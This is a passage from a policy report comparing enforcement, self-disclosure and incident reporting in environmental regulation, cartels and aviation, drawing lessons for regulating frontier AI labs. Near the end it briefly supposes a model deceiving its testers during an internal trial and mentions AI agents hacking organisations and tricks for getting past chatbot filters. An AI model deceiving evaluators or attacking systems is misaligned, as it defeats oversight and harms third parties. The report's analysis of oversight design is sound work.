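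Her evidence on advice is weaker than the number of businesses suggests, because she measured federal visits by region and there are only ten regions. One region reported 1,465 visits per 100,000 sites and another reported six, and most of the visits in the busiest region went to car-repair businesses. The result held when she excluded those businesses. State assistance programmes had no detectable effect, perhaps because they vary so much.

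Stafford found little evidence that advice works better where there is a serious threat behind it, although Scholz's tit-for-tat game implies that it should and the environmental agency has long said so about its own programme. Across all businesses, federal visits did less good in states with higher average penalties, while among the smallest waste producers they did more good, but both effects were tiny. She also found that states with their own assistance programmes were less likely to inspect the smallest producers, so advice had probably replaced some inspections in those states.

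Other environmental research supports the use of penalties. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found in 2005 that when a regulator penalised one plant, violations at other plants fell by about two-thirds, as much as at the penalised plant. Giving plants information had no such effect. In a 2008 article, they found that a sanction against one plant reduced pollution across its state by 7%, partly because plants already within their limits cut their discharges further. Ishwardat and colleagues summarise both articles.

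These effects on other plants are useful evidence because the regulator did not pick those plants for their own faults. A researcher who checks only whether the fined plant improved will miss most of the fine's effect.

The kind of rule may matter as well. Raymond Burby found in 1995 that the best-performing American state programmes to control soil erosion from urban building tended to be highly coercive. In 1993, he and Robert Paterson had found that cooperation did much more for compliance with performance standards, which set a result and leave the method to the firm, than with rules that specify the method. Under a performance standard, an official can discuss different ways of reaching the target with the firm, but a rule requiring a particular type of fence leaves little to negotiate.

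### Random assignment

The best way to remove the selection problem is to choose firms for inspection at random, as California's workplace safety inspectors sometimes do. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs. The researchers detected no harm to employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.

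The trial by Levine and colleagues is much stronger evidence than anything from the nursing homes or chemical plants, but it compared inspection with no inspection rather than strict inspectors with helpful ones. A safety inspection can include advice, orders to fix hazards and fines, and we can't tell from the trial which of these prevented the injuries.

Researchers could also randomise parts of an agency's style, and at least one small experiment has tried this. In 2018, Van Duin and colleagues ran a field experiment in which some firms received a supportive letter from a regulator and others received a letter that did not express support. Firms that got the supportive letter later produced better reports than the rules required, but only if they expected to grow. A letter is a very mild form of cooperation and better reporting is a modest result, but the experiment shows that agencies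 could test much more of what they do.

Regulators could more easily defend randomising their first response to a minor violation, such as a phone call or a formal notice, than randomising penalties. Random penalties would mean letting some known offenders off by lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a federal trial that covered workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate, so danger alone doesn't rule out random assignment.

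### What the reviews found

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review published by the Campbell Collaboration, is the most thorough review. It covers 265 studies of laws, penalties, inspections and other official measures against corporate lawbreaking. The reviewers called their overall findings inconclusive. They calculated 25 average effects. Sixteen pointed towards less offending, only four were statistically significant, and none was large.

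Penalties on their own had no consistent effect, whether the studies followed individuals, companies or whole areas. Only a combination of several kinds of measure consistently reduced offending. The average correlation between these combinations and offending was about 0.1, so they accounted for roughly 1% of the differences in offending between companies. Simpson and colleagues note that this fits the enforcement pyramid, which also relies on a mixture, but they had too few studies to test the idea properly.

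They also found that weaker studies tended to report stronger deterrence. Effects were larger in older studies, in those without statistical controls, and usually in those that relied on firms' own reports. The selection problem would instead make penalties look useless in crude studies, so some other bias must explain the pattern. One possibility is that prosecuted companies also get bad press, which may cause some of the deterrence that simple studies attribute to prosecution.

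The Utrecht review is more recent and covers 35 articles from 2000 onwards. More frequent inspections went with better behaviour in six of nine studies, and sanctions did so in six of twelve. Eight studies compared deterrence with cooperation:

| Result | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Similar effects | 4 |
| Deterrence worked better | 3 |
| Cooperation worked better | 1 |

Ishwardat and colleagues describe their review as nonsystematic. They searched with Google Scholar and accepted that they would miss some articles. They also counted results without weighting them, so a small survey counts as much as a large statistical study. The Dutch financial regulator paid for most of the work. Of the 35 studies, 22 took place only in the United States. The table is stronger evidence of disagreement among researchers than of a slight lead for deterrence.

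Firms that knew the rules complied better in five of the six studies that measured knowledge. Social pressure and a sense of duty were associated with better behaviour in every study that measured them. In one survey by May, 80% of American homebuilders said civic duty motivated them to comply, while 29% cited fear of penalties. People like to credit their conscience, so the true gap is probably smaller. All the homebuilders who answered also said that a recent inspection had motivated them, so inspections may work partly as reminders, even for people who don't think they fear penalties.

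Cooperation also seems to need effort to improve compliance. In one study in the Utrecht review, health regulators and the HIV clinics they oversaw worked together to decide how the rules should apply and to prepare reports. The clinics complied better and did more than the rules required. In Shimshack and Ward's study, just sending firms information did not improve compliance. In Nielsen and Parker's survey, tit-for-tat went with better compliance at only two of the six stages of firms' dealings with the regulator.

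Newer work has not settled the question. *Real effects of non-punitive regulatory interventions* (2025), a doctoral thesis, notes that researchers have mostly studied how firms respond to punishment, although much of what regulators do is not punitive. Simpson and Van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, observe that criminologists and scholars of regulation ask many of the same questions about enforcement from different starting points.

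### Comparing countries

Comparing countries avoids part of the selection problem, since a country doesn't choose its overall style of enforcement to suit a particular factory. In a 2000 article, the political scientist Marco Verweij compared the Rhine with the Great Lakes of North America. By the late 1990s, industry was releasing less toxic pollution into the Rhine, although the laws protecting the Great Lakes were stricter. Verweij argued that American companies and officials fought over each requirement, so companies did little more than the law required. Companies on the Rhine had better relations with officials and voluntarily invested in cleaner production.

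Other explanations are possible. In 1986 a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel washed pesticides into the Rhine and killed fish far downstream, and the governments along the river agreed on a clean-up programme the following year. The fire gave companies on the Rhine a recent and very public reason to invest in pollution control, which companies on the Great Lakes did not have. Verweij's case is good evidence that a river can get cleaner without the strictest law, but weaker evidence that friendly relations caused the improvement.

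By contrast, Earnhart and Glicksman report that Kathryn Harrison's 1995 study of pulp and paper mills found significantly lower compliance with water-pollution rules in Canada, where officials mostly took a cooperative approach, than in the United States. Both findings can be true, because Harrison measured compliance and Verweij measured pollution. A mill that fully complies with a weak limit can still pollute more than one that misses a strict limit.

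A 2003 study by Robert Kagan and colleagues compared 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Regulators with a reputation for toughness and those with a reputation for cooperation got similar results. The attitudes of a mill's managers mattered more. Mills whose managers cared more about the environment complied better and were more likely to do more than the rules required.

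Kagan and Lee Axelrad's *Regulatory Encounters* (2000) collects case studies of multinationals that ran similar operations in the United States and in other rich democracies. Comparing the same company across countries keeps its technology and internal culture roughly constant. American regulation was usually more legalistic and punitive, and cost the companies more in lawyers, paperwork and delay, but in most cases it did not clearly protect the public better. However, a multinational may set one worldwide standard to satisfy its toughest regulator. If so, strict American enforcement could also be protecting people in the other countries, and the comparison would not show it.

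National enforcement styles also have their own causes. *Politics of Legalism* (1995), a comparison of nursing-home regulation, found both the law and its enforcement less formal in Australia than in the United States. It suggests that the difference may reflect greater trust in Australia among politicians, officials, the industry and groups representing residents. An American agency would not gain that trust by copying the Australian inspectors' manner.

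Day and Klein raise a related difficulty in *The Regulation of Nursing Homes*, which compares Britain and the United States. A researcher who studies one industry in two countries can't tell whether a difference between their officials comes from the countries or the industry. If British and American officials differ in the same way over other industries, the difference probably comes from the countries. If not, it may have more to do with nursing homes. Studying more sites doesn't help much, because there are still only two countries, and they differ in their courts, their politics and much else.

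A comparison of this kind can disprove the claim that firms behave well only under harsh enforcement, since one clean river under mild enforcement is a counterexample. It can't show how much cleaner the Great Lakes would have become if American officials had changed their approach.

### Rare disasters

Almost all of this evidence concerns frequent events, such as failed standards in nursing homes, audits at chemical plants, workplace injuries and violations of waste rules. Stafford's data do not distinguish a missing form from an immediate threat to public health, because the government's records were not detailed enough.

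On ordinary compliance, the evidence supports with reasonable confidence that inspections reduce injuries and usually improve compliance, and that penalties sometimes work and can influence unpenalized firms too. It also supports helping firms understand the rules, which can work especially well for smaller firms. It is uncertain whether a strict or friendly manner adds much to these effects, and the better studies suggest that the difference is often small.

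Much less is known about how enforcement style affects disasters, mainly because disasters are rare. Suppose one workplace in 1,000 has a disaster each year. If researchers followed 409 uninspected workplaces, the number in the Californian control group, for four years, they would expect between one and two disasters. If inspections halved the risk, they would expect about one in an inspected group of the same size, and they could not distinguish that difference from chance. To detect a halving of the risk reliably, they would need about 12,000 workplaces in each group.

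Some evidence suggests that serious failures don't follow the same pattern as minor ones, so studying minor failures may not show how enforcement affects serious ones. Ishwardat and colleagues describe a 2003 comparison of American states whose hazardous-waste regulators had different styles. Education and guidance were associated with fewer minor violations but not with fewer major ones. Tougher enforcement was not associated with fewer violations of either kind.

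Injury rates can mislead in the same way. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that the company had relied on falling personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. Those rates mostly reflect events such as slips and falls, which have little to do with whether a tank will overflow and ignite. An inspector who cut injuries at the refinery by 9% might have done nothing to prevent the explosion.

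For rare disasters, the effect of enforcement style on what inspectors learn from firms may matter more than its effect on the ordinary rate of violations. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, followed a mines inspectorate over 20 years and found that when trust between inspectors and companies broke down, the two sides stopped talking, companies withheld information, and accident investigations inside the firms suffered. This is a single case study, but in mining a small warning can precede many deaths, and inspectors can't act on warnings they don't hear about.

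The statistical problem is worse for frontier AI because there are only a handful of frontier labs, their models change every few months, and the failures that worry governments most have not happened. No study like the one Levine and colleagues ran in California could show which enforcement style would prevent those failures.

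## What makes firms disclose their own violations?

Self-disclosure means telling the regulator about a violation or failure before the regulator finds it. Firms might otherwise keep these problems secret, so agencies usually offer something in return for disclosure. The most studied of these incentives is the EPA's Audit Policy, which dates from December 1995 and reduces fines for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. By 2020, according to EPA (2021), more than 10,000 companies and other organisations had used it to report violations at nearly 28,000 sites.

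### What the Audit Policy offers

An EPA fine combines the money that a violator saved by breaking the rule (the "economic benefit") with a punishment that grows with the seriousness of the violation (the "gravity" component). The Audit Policy waives the punishment but lets the agency collect the savings. According to the policy's current text, EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), collecting the savings gives firms less reason to delay compliance and keeps competitors that paid for compliance on time from losing out.

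To escape the whole punishment, a company must meet nine conditions:

- It found the violation through an environmental audit or a similar system for checking its own compliance.
- It found it voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already required.
- It told the EPA in writing within 21 days.
- It did so before officials or an outside party would probably have found the violation.
- It corrected the violation, in most cases within 60 days, and repaired any harm.
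- It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
- It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites in the past five.
- The violation did no serious harm, posed no "imminent and substantial endangerment", and did not breach an existing order or settlement.
- It cooperated with the agency.

A company that finds a violation by chance but meets the other eight conditions still gets a 75% reduction in its penalty. The extra 25% is a reward for looking for violations, an incentive a firm may need if it would be safer not knowing about them.

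Suppose a plant saved $40,000 by putting off a repair, and the EPA would add a punishment of $160,000.

| How the violation comes to light | Savings repaid | Punishment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inspector finds it | $40,000 | $160,000 | $200,000 |
| The plant finds it by chance and reports it | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| The plant finds it in an audit and reports it | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

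Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, the plant should report a violation found in an audit if it thinks the chance of detection is above 20%, and one found by accident if it thinks the chance is above 40%. But if the savings were $150,000 and the punishment $50,000, reporting would cost at least $150,000, so the plant should report only if it thinks the chance of detection is at least 75%. The policy is therefore most generous for violations that saved the firm little, such as forgetting to file a form.

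The EPA will also generally not recommend criminal prosecution of companies that meet the conditions, although the Justice Department makes the final decision and guilty individuals remain liable. The agency promises not to routinely request audit reports to start investigations.

The 21 days begin when any employee has reasonable grounds to believe that a violation may have occurred, so managers can't gain time by ignoring a technician who noticed it.

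### What prompts a disclosure

*Coerced Confessions* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2008) used data on the Audit Policy from across the United States to study which facilities disclosed violations. Facilities were more likely to disclose if officials had recently inspected them, brought an enforcement action against them, or targeted them through a "compliance incentive program". In these programmes the EPA urges a whole industry to check itself for a particular problem and warns that inspections may follow. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) quotes a letter offering small steel mills the chance to comply before the agency and the states stepped up inspections.

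Stafford's *Should you turn yourself in?* (2007) found that hazardous waste facilities that inspectors visited often were more likely to disclose violations than those with little chance of a visit. The prospect of inspection also leads companies to look for violations. In a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey that the EPA cites, more than 90% of the companies that audited their environmental compliance said they did so partly to find violations before inspectors did.

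Paul Stretesky's *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared companies that had used the Audit Policy with companies that could have but did not. It found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions made a company more likely to use the policy, although large companies used it more than small ones. The studies that did find a link also face the selection problem, because the sites that officials inspect most often probably have more to disclose. Short and Toffel's finding is still the most plausible, because it fits both Stafford's result and what companies say about their motives.

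If fear of inspectors prompts firms to disclose violations, weaker enforcement should lead to fewer disclosures. *Client Notice EPA Memorandum* (Fish and Walkley, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the EPA told its staff to put compliance ahead of aggressive enforcement. The agency and its critics disagree about whether enforcement had already weakened. EPA (2026) counts 2,127 civil cases concluded in fiscal 2025, the most in nine years. *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* (Stoll and Fredrickson, 2026) cites three independent analyses that found a record fall. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025* lists 538 disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities, close to the usual number since 2016. That fiscal year ended two months before the memo, so it's too early to see the memo's effect.

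Several states have gone further than the EPA. Some have immunity laws, which spare a company from penalties for violations it reports. Others have privilege laws, which keep its audit documents away from investigators and courts. Short and Toffel found some evidence that immunity laws increase disclosure, but none that privilege laws do. One likely reason is that immunity rewards only firms that report, while privilege also protects a firm that audits itself, finds a violation and keeps quiet. The EPA opposes both, arguing that immunity prevents penalties that match the seriousness of a violation, and that privilege hides the causes of violations from officials and the people they harmed.

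### What firms disclose

Firms still disclose mostly paperwork violations, as they did when Pfaff and Sanchirico studied the policy. By the EPA's count, 55.3% of the violations firms disclosed through its online system between fiscal 2016 and 2020 fell under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. This law requires firms to report the hazardous chemicals they store and release, so that communities can plan for accidents. Breaking it is a paperwork offence, but not always a trivial one, since a fire crew may need to know which chemicals are in a burning warehouse.

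Firms may be trying to distract officials from worse problems, as Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested, but there are more innocent explanations. The Audit Policy excludes many serious violations by design. A plant that exceeds a pollution limit often finds out through a monitor that the law requires, so the discovery doesn't count as voluntary. Other laws require companies to report large spills immediately, so companies would have no reason to use the policy for them. Given the sums above, paperwork violations are also the cheapest to confess.

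The EPA's online disclosure system, which opened in 2015, gives firms another reason to disclose mainly paperwork violations. If a firm discloses a reporting violation under the right-to-know law and meets all the conditions, the system usually sends a notice that the matter is closed without a penalty. For almost everything else it sends only an acknowledgement, and the EPA decides whether to reduce the penalty only if it later considers enforcement. A firm with a serious violation therefore has to disclose it without knowing what the penalty will be. The system can't explain Pfaff and Sanchirico's findings, which predate it, but it may help explain why the pattern has continued.

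Confessing to a violation can distract officials only if they then look less closely at the firm. It also matters whether the firms that confess have something worse to hide.

### What happens after a disclosure

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined both questions with data on facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, the main American air-pollution law. The study matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with more than 19,000 that had not. The matched facilities were in the same industry and had identical numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the disclosure. The study then followed them for up to five years.

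The study measured performance by counting accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer releases than expected from the comparison group, or about one fewer every three years at facilities that had averaged 1.7 a year. Inspections fell by 17%. The whole improvement seems to have come from facilities with no recent violations on record, where releases and inspections both fell by 23%. Among facilities with a recent violation, releases fell by 7%, which is small enough to be chance, and inspections did not fall.

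These results count against the distraction theory, at least for air pollution. Officials eased off, but mainly at facilities that went on to have fewer accidents. They did not ease off at facilities with bad records, and some were suspicious of any firm that disclosed a violation. A former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that the agency had tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag". Of two inspectors they spoke to, one said a disclosure would make her less suspicious of a firm, and the other said it would make him more suspicious.

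Accident figures are a better measure here than inspection results. In their 2007 version, Toffel and Short found that inspections after a disclosure were more than twice as likely to find no violations, but they acknowledged that an inspector who has come to like a firm may record fewer of them. Firms report accidental releases themselves, so an inspector's attitude can't affect those figures. A firm could under-report its releases, but many disclosures were about missing chemical reports, and a firm that has just admitted to poor reporting will probably report more fully afterwards. That would make its accidents appear to rise rather than fall.

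The matching can't rule out every other cause. A new plant manager might order an audit, disclose what it found and also replace the old tanks, in which case the manager, not the Audit Policy, prevented the accidents. Toffel and Short treat disclosure mainly as a signal that a firm is well run, since a badly run firm takes a bigger risk by inviting officials to look at it. That signal can help an agency decide where to inspect even if disclosure itself changes nothing.

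Stafford's study of hazardous waste complicates this. She too found that facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected afterwards, but those with poor records benefited more than those with good ones. She suggests that some firms may disclose strategically to get this relief. The two studies concern different laws and different inspectors, and nobody has explained why they disagree. Stafford's finding is about inspections, not the firms' later behaviour, so it shows that firms could benefit from using disclosure to distract regulators, but not that they did so.

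It's also unclear whether the policy improved compliance across the country. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, tested this for hazardous waste. Some later economists have summarised her results as a positive effect, and others as no significant effect. Any national effect would be hard to detect because disclosures are so few. They covered only 957 facilities in fiscal 2025, while the EPA regulates hundreds of thousands of hazardous-waste producers alone.

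The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Additional Internal Controls Would Improve the EPA's System for Electronic Disclosure* (2022) found that five of the EPA's ten regional offices were not screening firms' disclosures for crimes or imminent dangers. Two of them thought headquarters was doing it, and one had no access to the system. A firm that wanted to hide a serious problem among minor ones would have had a fair chance of success in those five regions. The agency had refused relief because of such a concern fewer than 12 times in 25 years, including one case in which a chemical release forced the surrounding community to evacuate. The EPA agreed to write national guidance and train its staff.

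### How cartels are different

Price-fixing, unlike most pollution violations, involves several companies, and any of them can report the others. In August 1993 the US Justice Department began granting automatic immunity to only the first company in a cartel to confess, along with its staff. An earlier leniency programme, which left the decision to officials, had attracted few confessions. By the late 1990s applicants for immunity had become the department's main source of cartel cases, and more than 50 other competition authorities have since adopted similar programmes.

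Suppose two firms are fixing prices. Each would pay a fine of 100 if convicted, and the authorities have a 20% chance of catching them without a confession. Continuing the cartel is worth 30 to each firm, so each expects a net gain of 10 if both keep quiet. If only one confesses, it pays nothing and the other pays 100. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first and an expected fine of 50.

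| | Rival keeps quiet | Rival confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps quiet** | 10 | −100 |
| **Firm confesses** | 0 | −50 |

The firm does best to keep quiet if it trusts its rival. But if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that the rival will confess, it should confess first. Without the immunity offer, confessing would cost 100 whatever the rival did, so neither firm would consider it. The programme works by making each firm afraid that the other will confess, and once they are, the authorities may not need to do much detecting themselves.

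Nobody can count undetected cartels, so it's difficult to tell whether leniency reduces the total number. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Nathan Miller (2009) worked out how the number of discovered cartels should change over time. If leniency helps detection, discoveries should jump when the offer begins. If it also deters firms from forming cartels, discoveries should then fall below their old level. Miller tested these predictions on every American cartel indictment over 20 years, and the results fit both better detection and stronger deterrence.

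This is indirect evidence, and it depends on his model. Fines for price-fixing also rose sharply in the 1990s, which could have discouraged cartels even without leniency. In theory a leniency programme can even lead to more cartels, for example if officials are so busy with confessions that they stop looking for cartels whose members trust each other. But laboratory experiments have generally found that leniency makes people less likely to form cartels, and the large number of confessions after 1993 is hard to explain without the new leniency offer.

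### Which results apply to frontier labs?

The best-supported finding is that firms report their own violations when they think someone will find out anyway. Pollution can leave dead fish or a reading on a neighbour's monitor, and a cartel leaves overcharged customers and other members who know about it. A model that deceives its testers during an internal trial may leave nothing except a log on the lab's own servers. If a regulator has a 2% chance of learning about it and the fine is 100, staying silent has an expected cost of 2, while a lab that reports would pay 10 even with a 90% discount. A full waiver would remove the fine but not the other downsides of reporting.

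So copying the Audit Policy's discounts without giving officials a way to look inside labs would probably produce few reports of internal failures. It would work better for failures that affect outsiders. When AI agents hacked other organisations in the summer of 2026, the victims might have noticed and complained. The EPA can't watch hundreds of thousands of waste producers, but there are so few frontier labs that a modest agency could assign staff to each one.

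The race between cartel members to confess first is harder to reproduce among AI labs, because a lab that hides a dangerous test result has no accomplice in another company. Its own employees are the nearest equivalent. Under the Audit Policy, a company already loses its claim to relief once a whistleblower has told the authorities. If lab staff could report safely, managers would have to assume that one of them might, which would give the lab a reason to report first. Contractors and outside testers could create the same pressure. Labs also build their models in similar ways, so several could discover the same weakness, and a government could reward the first to report it. But to punish the others, it would have to prove that they knew about it.

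Toffel and Short found that disclosure is a good sign at firms with clean records, but regulators of frontier labs can't make much use of this yet. The labs don't have years of inspections behind them, so an official can't tell whether a lab with no recorded violations is careful or just hasn't been examined. Easing scrutiny of a lab because it has reported something would therefore be risky. Labs could also report so many minor faults, such as the latest trick for getting past a chatbot's filters, that an agency with few technical staff might miss a serious one.

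The EPA Audit Policy's requirement that discovery be voluntary would cause trouble if a government applied it to AI. A lab would earn no credit for a danger it found through a legally required test, so fewer findings would qualify as the law demanded more testing. A duty to report would not cause this problem, because the condition concerns only whether the firm had to look for the violation. California could therefore keep its requirement to report critical safety incidents and still reduce penalties for labs that found the problem through tests the law did not require.

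The exclusion of serious dangers is the larger obstacle. The EPA gives no relief for a violation that may have presented an imminent and substantial endangerment, even if nobody was hurt. That is defensible for a chemical plant, because other laws require it to report a major release at once and the release is usually hard to hide. But a near miss at a frontier lab, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, might be known only to the lab. A government would want reports of near misses most, yet under the EPA's terms the lab would get nothing for making one. Aviation, by contrast, built its reporting schemes largely around near misses.

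## How did aviation get people to report mistakes?

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators then learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain.

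United had warned its own pilots, but there was no way to pass the details on to other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Linda Connell, who until 2018 ran the reporting system that grew out of the accident, says in *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, that United also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA, which licenses pilots and can fine or suspend them, didn't know what to do with the information, she says.

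### Why NASA collects the reports

The FAA first tried to collect reports itself. It had offered immunity for reports of near collisions in the air since 1968, and in May 1975 it extended the offer to reports of any unsafe condition. Pilots and controllers who reported in time would not be disciplined, except in cases of recklessness, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, crimes or accidents, according to an official chronology in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008).

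Connell says the FAA's programme received no reports in its first six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that a reporting system could work only if someone else received the reports. A pilot who used the FAA's programme had to confess to the agency that could suspend him and trust it to keep its promise.

In August 1975 the FAA agreed that NASA, which does aeronautical research and has no power to punish pilots, would collect the reports instead. The FAA would pay for the system and waive penalties. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976 and, by NASA's count, received 1,464 reports in its first quarter. The FAA had already been offering immunity, so having NASA collect the reports probably explains much of the increase. Some pilots may also have held back in 1975 because they knew NASA was about to take over.

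*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine American industries and notes that few reporting systems try both to learn from failures and to punish them. People who expect a fine are less likely to report. The FAA still punishes pilots, but it has to find its own evidence.

### What happens to a report

NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an issue of the system's monthly newsletter, includes a report from a private pilot who was flying alone up the California coast. The pilot called air traffic control at least four times for permission to cross the controlled airspace around Monterey and got no reply. The pilot then descended to pass beneath the outer part of that airspace, followed the shoreline east and strayed half a mile into the core for about a minute. Even low-flying aircraft need to be in contact with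 controllers there.

The pilot admitted losing track of the airspace and choosing a poor route. The pilot also reported that radio reception south of Carmel had been bad for years and that a transceiver on a nearby ridge would fix it. An inspector who saw the incursion on radar would have known that the pilot had broken a rule, but might never have learned about the radio problem.

The top strip of the reporting form holds the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts with aviation experience read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and one of them may phone the reporter with questions. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It then removes anything else that could identify the people involved, often replacing an airport's name with "ZZZ", and destroys the original report.

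The strip matters if the FAA finds out about the violation in some other way. The rules in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) allow the agency to record that the pilot broke the law, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
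- the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

Reporting a mistake to NASA doesn't make the FAA more likely to discover it, and it removes the penalty if the FAA does. A pilot therefore has a reason to report however small the chance of being caught. A company that uses the EPA's Audit Policy, by contrast, must disclose its violation to the agency that would otherwise fine it.

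The waiver doesn't let pilots keep making mistakes without penalty, because a recorded violation prevents them from using it again for five years. The waiver also can't be the only reason people report, since about 42% of reports involve no violation, according to Connell.

NASA doesn't protect everyone who writes to it. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with copies of both to the FAA, and it leaves the names in. A pilot who deliberately broke a rule without committing a crime or having an accident loses the waiver, but the FAA still can't use the report as evidence.

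If a report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever could fix it, such as an airport, an airline or the FAA. NASA and the FAA discuss the most important alerts every month. NASA also publishes some reports in its newsletter and in a database that anyone can search. When Connell retired, the database held about 7% of the reports NASA had received.

### What reporting has changed

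The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. In June 2026 it received 11,992. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent almost half of those, and flight attendants, private pilots, controllers, dispatchers and mechanics sent most of the rest. The system has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976.

Some reports lead directly to fixes. After one NASA alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that crews could miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and arranged to correct them. Pilots also complained that the mirrors of a solar power plant in the California desert were blinding them. NASA alerted the authorities, the plant eventually repositioned its mirrors, and the complaints died down.

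NASA also credits the reports with helping to shape wider rules, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential tasks and conversation during critical parts of a flight. The evidence for this is weaker, because other people were pressing for the same changes and NASA is judging its own programme. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

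A report can also achieve nothing, because NASA can pass on a warning but cannot order anyone to act on it. In the newsletter that printed the Monterey report, a controller described a small aircraft on a collision course with a jet landing at Teterboro, near New York. The controller was "absolutely begging" for someone to review the approach, and wrote that controllers had complained about it for years.

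The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. A runway with many reports may be dangerous, or it may just be busy and used by conscientious crews. Reports to NASA fell by 39% in 2020, mainly because there were far fewer flights during the pandemic. Some of the earlier growth in reports came from airlines starting to forward their own employees' reports. By September 2010, according to NASA, 142 of 149 airline staff programmes had an electronic link to the system.

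NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA does not check whether reports are true. Reporting is also voluntary, so the people who report are not a representative sample. Researchers can sometimes estimate how many events go unreported. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. But bird strikes are easier to count than misheard instructions, because they usually leave remains or a dent, while a misheard instruction may leave no trace outside the crew's memory.

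### Reporting to an employer

NASA's system can show that crews at many airlines misread the same chart, but it is less suited to correcting one airline's checklist. Many American airlines therefore run an Aviation Safety Action Program, through which their own employees report mistakes. A committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the union reviews the reports, and the FAA gives limited immunity to employees who report.

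The weakness of airlines' own reporting programmes is that the employer holds the information. *ASRS*, a paper that NASA published in about 2002, warned that employees might hold back details about themselves and their colleagues, and that companies might suppress reports that could embarrass them or help competitors. Other airlines might also never hear about a hazard that one airline has found, as happened with United's warning in 1974. Copying the reports to NASA solves this last problem, and most airlines with such programmes support it.

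Participation can also change for reasons that have little to do with safety. In one programme for charter operators, reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) lists better safety and the end of winter weather as possible reasons, but also says members may simply have reported less. After a full year of data, the foundation still planned to watch for "reporting fatigue", according to its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*.

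The European Union took a different approach with Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. Pilots, controllers, engineers and other listed staff must report events that may pose a significant risk to safety, normally to their employer and within 72 hours. The employer then has 72 hours to inform the national authority. Staff can report lesser hazards voluntarily.

The regulation combines this duty with just culture, a policy of punishing recklessness and concealment but not honest mistakes that people report. A mistake counts as honest if the person's conduct was in keeping with their training and experience. Governments may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent violation that they know about only because someone reported it, and employers may not penalise the person who reported it. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk.

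A duty to report makes it riskier to stay silent, especially in a cockpit with two pilots. If only one reports an event, the other has broken the law and can't easily claim to have forgotten it. But the European system also requires more trust from the people who report. Someone at the company will often know who made the report, and the regulation leaves national criminal law in place, so a prosecutor may still investigate a mistake that the aviation authority would forgive.

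### The Southwest Airlines case

An airline can also report its own violations through the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, and receives a letter instead of a fine if the FAA accepts its report. The violation must be unintentional. The airline must stop it immediately, report it before the FAA finds out by other means, and propose a lasting solution with a schedule and a follow-up audit. Scovel (2008), then the Transportation Department's inspector general, explained these conditions to Congress in *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs*, after the FAA had ignored most of them at Southwest Airlines.

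The violation concerned missed checks for cracks in the fuselage of older Boeing 737s. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to check certain 737 models every 4,500 flights once a plane had made 35,000. On 14 March 2007 Southwest discovered that it had missed some of these checks, and the next day it told the FAA supervisor responsible for its maintenance.

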